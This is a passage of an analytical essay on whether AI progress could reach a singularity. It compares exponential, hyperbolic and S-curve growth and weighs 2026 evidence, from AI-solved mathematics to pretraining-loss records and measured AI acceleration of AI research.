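In the same interview, Altman called for a limit on how far AI may surpass people, so that they can still understand it and predict the future. Such a limit makes sense only if someone can tell how close AI is to it. If Kelly is right that the transition is completely imperceptible from within, nobody would know when to stop.

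### What mathematicians noticed

Mathematics provides a better test than Altman's remarks of whether people would notice a turning point. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each with an AI-generated solution to a well-known open problem. Two days later, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) published responses from mathematicians. Roman Sauer, who found one of his own favorite techniques used in two unrelated solutions, wrote, "I am stunned." Xiaolei Wu saw that almost all the major open problems in his field had been solved, and said he had expected this perhaps a year later. Nicholas Williams felt it was "the end of an era" in which solving problems set mathematicians apart. Henry Bradford reported "disorientation and bewilderment".

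*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December, AIs and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. djbinder saw no precedent in the history of science. The closest comparison was with professional Go players after the program AlphaGo, but those players could keep competing with one another, whereas a theorem stays proved after the first proof.

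One of the solved problems, the Riemann hypothesis, had served as a marker for decades. On November 20, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI, Claude, proved this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who said that people had named this result in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Kurzweil's argument requires a threshold like this, which people chose beforehand and could see AI cross. Yudkowsky still had to argue for the result's importance, reasoning that the same methods should work on anything with a definite test, including the improvement of AI itself.

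The surprise also counts against Kelly's argument, which implies that people will think the great event is just ahead. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters a week earlier had instead expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035.

So the claim that insiders can't perceive a transition looks false for mathematics, at least if this was a transition of the kind Kelly meant. But transitions are unusually easy to notice in mathematics, because mathematicians already had a list of open problems, and a problem is either solved or not. They also need no laboratory, so the delays that Kelly describes in *Thinkism* hardly apply. Those delays still affect medicine. Rentosertib, a lung drug created with generative AI, has reached a trial that Sanders describes as enrolling 320 patients over 52 weeks, and faster thinking won't shorten the trial by much.

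Kelly could answer that the mathematicians noticed only the speed. A count of solved problems uses a list drawn up under the old rules, and in his view the real change lies in new rules that nobody can see yet. Some of the reactions fit this answer. Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are worth making, and Bradford didn't know what a realistic path into the profession would now look like. But if a change can't be the real transition because people notice it at the time, then no observation could count against Kelly's view. He would need to say in advance what the new rules might be, just as Kurzweil needs to name his threshold.

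The claim is more plausible in a weaker form, that people can notice a turning point as it happens but still need hindsight to date it. The mathematician Olle Häggström had called October 6 arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. Less than seven weeks later, in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), he considered giving that title to November 20 instead. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) opens with a joke about the confusion: "Math died last week. Or was it the week before?"

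Nobody can rank an event straight away, because its importance depends partly on what follows it. This kind of hindsight has nothing to do with higher levels of perception. Recessions are also dated in hindsight. In December 2008, after a great many people had already lost their jobs, the committee of economists that dates U.S. recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007.

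## What if growth is faster or slower than exponential?

In his objection about charts, Kelly wrote that the singularity is near at any end point on the time line "as long as you are in exponential growth". His argument therefore holds only if the doubling time is constant. If doubling times shrink fast enough, the curve has a pole, meaning that it goes to infinity at a finite date, and that date stays the same however close the observer gets.

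The simplest example is the hyperbola *x* = *k*/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date of the pole. If the pole is 40 years away, the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 10 and the third 5. The growth rate is 1/(*T* − *t*), so an observer can find the years remaining by dividing 1 by the current growth rate. At 2.5 percent a year the pole is 40 years away, and at 5 percent it is 20 years away.

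The table applies this rule to a hyperbola and to an exponential that starts out growing at the same rate.

| Year | Hyperbola: growth rate | Pole by the rule | Exponential: growth rate | Pole by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | year 40 | 2.5% | year 40 |
| 20 | 5% | year 40 | 2.5% | year 60 |
| 30 | 10% | year 40 | 2.5% | year 70 |
| 35 | 20% | year 40 | 2.5% | year 75 |

If growth is hyperbolic, the rule puts the pole at year 40 whenever an observer applies it, but if growth is exponential, it gives a false pole that is always 40 years away, like Kelly's traveling mirage. An observer in year 0 couldn't tell the two cases apart from the growth rate alone, but could by repeating the calculation in year 20, when the predicted pole would still be year 40 under hyperbolic growth but would have moved to year 60 under exponential growth.

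### Where a pole comes from

A hyperbola arises when growth feeds back on itself strongly enough. A standard way to write this is

d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*^(1 + *e*)

where d*x*/d*t* is the speed at which *x* grows, *a* is a positive constant and *e* sets the strength of the feedback. If *e* is zero, speed is proportional to size and growth is exponential. In general, each doubling takes 2^(−*e*) times as long as the one before. When *e* is above zero, the doubling times therefore shrink by a fixed proportion, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The hyperbola in the table has *e* = 1. When *e* is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last, and *x* grows more slowly than any exponential.

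Even very small values of *e* change the outcome. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. With *e* = 0.1, the second takes about 1.87 years and the pole is 30 years from the start. With *e* = −0.1, the second takes about 2.14 years and there is no pole. Measurements of technology are rarely precise enough to distinguish 1.87 years from 2.14.

For an intelligence explosion, *x* is the ability of whatever is designing the next AI. Kelly's second objection was that people may not be Type 3 minds, the kind needed to start a loop in which each mind designs a smarter one. But a Type 3 mind guarantees only that the loop starts. If each generation took twice as long to design as the one before, intelligence would keep rising but would not explode. Kelly allowed for this when he wrote that greater intelligence might have to evolve slowly.

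He also suggested that, if evolution counts as learning, intelligence has been bootstrapping itself all along, with "no discontinuity" to map. That doesn't rule out a pole, because a hyperbola also has no discontinuity until it reaches *T*.

Kurzweil's reply was mostly about whether people could build the first mind. Besides placing chimps just below the threshold, he pointed out that people can already look inside the brain and simulate some of what they find. He put the compressed information in the human genome at 30 to 100 million bytes, and concluded that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. If he was right that scientists could soon copy that design, people are clever enough to build a mind. But we can infer very little from the design's simplicity about how hard the second and third minds would be to improve, so it leaves *e* open.

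### Do improvements get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks good ideas get harder to find as research proceeds. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace by adding people and money. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AIs wouldn't remove the problem, because the easy discoveries would still be gone.

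This objection is serious, but it doesn't determine the sign of *e*. Suppose that each doubling of *x* multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by 2^*b*, and the research that AIs can do in a year by 2^*c*. Each doubling then takes 2^(*b* − *c*) times as long as the last, so *e* = *c* − *b*. Thorstad's pond argument shows that *b* is above zero, and a pole requires *c* to be greater than *b*.

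In his chip example, research productivity fell eighteenfold over roughly 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before, which makes *b* about 0.19. If AIs did all the research on chips, and each doubling made them more than 14 percent more productive, the loop would speed up. That is a fairly low threshold, but other fields may have a higher one, and the figures for drugs look much worse.

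Thorstad's other arguments concern *c*. One is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Some of this result depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means expected scores of about ten to one, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in those odds.

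Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research needs experiments, chips and electricity as well as ideas. Any one of these could keep *c* low, and growth could reach infinity in a finite time only if all of them sped up without limit. Thorstad contrasts this with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

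### Has anything ever grown like this?

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, wrote in the center's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows super-exponentially over time. He added, correctly, that faster-than-exponential growth need not produce a pole, a finite time at which the quantity becomes infinite. If successive doublings took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would still grow without limit.

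Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post. World output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, he wrote, but over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than that. Population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. At those rates, it doubles in about 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 70 years. Christiano didn't expect the rate to rise forever. He wanted to know whether it could still reach 10 or 100 percent a year, because most people would call that a singularity even if the rate then stopped rising.

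Christiano has the better of the history, and Felten is right that nothing physical will become infinite. Both points apply to the most famous hyperbola of the last century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a formula to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this curve is almost the hyperbola in the table above. It reaches an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

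For 1975, the formula gives about 3.6 billion people, below the true figure of about 4 billion. But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, within a decade of the formula's publication, and by 2020 the formula was giving nearly 27 billion, more than three times the actual number. Growth had been driven by feedback, in which more people produced more food and technology, which led to more people. That feedback weakened once richer families chose to have fewer children.

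So a pole can stay at the same date through centuries of data, and growth can still fall short of it. The formula must fail by that date at the latest, and in this case it failed about sixty years earlier. Kelly's objection doesn't apply to von Foerster, whose date never moved. Von Foerster's mistake was to assume that *e* would stay the same.

### Ceilings

Modis (2012), whose milestones Kurzweil's chart draws on, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that exponential growth never lasts, because every natural exponential is the early part of an S-curve. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room left below a ceiling. Early on, the room hardly changes, so the curve looks exponential. The two curves differ by 15 percent when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, and Modis thinks nobody could overlook a gap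 that large.

He uses this to put a limit on future growth. He says growth that has reached less than a tenth of its ceiling can't yet have a serious effect on society, just as a seedling is still small enough for a rabbit to eat. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he concludes that anything now at the "knee" of its curve can grow by only another factor of 7 to 10.

The seedling is a poor analogy because a redwood at 5 percent of its final height is already taller than a person. How much a technology affects people depends on its size compared with them, not on how large it can eventually become.

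Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies level off, but thought new ones would replace them, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He told Kelly that his book discusses at length which paradigms could keep both hardware and software growing exponentially. Modis replied that successive small S-curves, separated by periods of slow growth, form a larger S-curve that also levels off.

Kurzweil's side has done better on chips so far. Modis expected at most three more chip generations, with transistor counts growing less than eightfold in total. Intel's Poulson chip, the newest on his graph, had 3.1 billion transistors. Thorstad gives 114 billion for the best circuit of 2022. That product joins two chips, so a fair comparison is 57 billion per chip, still an eighteenfold increase.

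Modis is surely right that there is a ceiling somewhere, but it is hard to find from early data. His S-curve for world population since 1900 stays below 10 billion through 2100. When he fits one to the data since the time of Christ, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion.

Estimates of the date at which a fitted hyperbola becomes infinite are just as fragile. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolas, partly as a joke, to five measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behavior. The formula was *y* = *k*/(*T* − *t*) + *c*, where *T* is the date at which the curve becomes infinite, and a program tried many values of *T* to find the best fit.

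For four of the five measures, the best-fitting date for the singularity was always the latest one the search allowed. A hyperbola is almost straight far from its pole, so when data rise in a straight line, moving the pole later keeps improving the fit. Extending the search from 2050 to 2100 would therefore move the predicted singularity from 2050 to 2100. Only the count of papers gave a date, a Tuesday in 2034, that didn't depend on where the search ended. Pedersen concluded that people's excitement was growing hyperbolically while the machines improved steadily.

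Even that overstates the evidence from some of the measures. An exam score can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't go to infinity at any date. The series on code had only two data points, which this formula fits perfectly for any *T*.

### What the 2026 measurements show

Much better data came out in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, which in this case came from OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called progress on this kind of prediction "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at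 about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This is a striking change, but it isn't a pole. A quantity that doubles every year and then switches to doubling every six months is still growing exponentially, only faster. It reaches any given threshold sooner but never becomes infinite. For a pole, the six months would have to become three, then six weeks, and so on. Two straight lines with one bend can't show a pattern like that. The steeper line also can't last very long. From 0.76, it would reach zero in about five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every piece of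 code perfectly.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also offers a more mundane explanation for the bend, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using ideas that had accumulated in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement, but doubts it.

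The models improved a great deal in those three years, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore does not mean a sevenfold change in the pace of AI.

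The most direct evidence about feedback comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further speedup. Outsiders can't check this very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

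Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labor would have to speed up to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms, in turn, depend on experiments as well as labor. In a simple model that weighs the two equally, labor would have to speed up four to nine times, the square of the speedup in algorithms. She guesses that the figure is now about ten, because ideas get harder to find.

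Cotra's last step uses Thorstad's premise that ideas keep getting harder to find, but reaches a very different conclusion. On that premise, AI has to contribute more and more just to hold progress at the new rate. If its contribution grows faster than that, progress would speed up again, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The blogger nostalgebraist reads the same record differently. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, each with a steady trend before and after. The two speedups didn't combine into a fourfold one. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI, a research organization, had found a similar pattern when it fitted several curves, including a hyperbola, to four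 measures of AI capability. Two straight lines, the second two to three times as steep as the first, fitted three of the measures best, and a single straight line best fitted the fourth.

Cotra and nostalgebraist should be able to settle this fairly soon. If Anthropic's speedup came from a new training method, its progress should continue at the new rate. If AI's contribution is compounding, progress should speed up again, and then again after a shorter interval, without a new method to explain each change.
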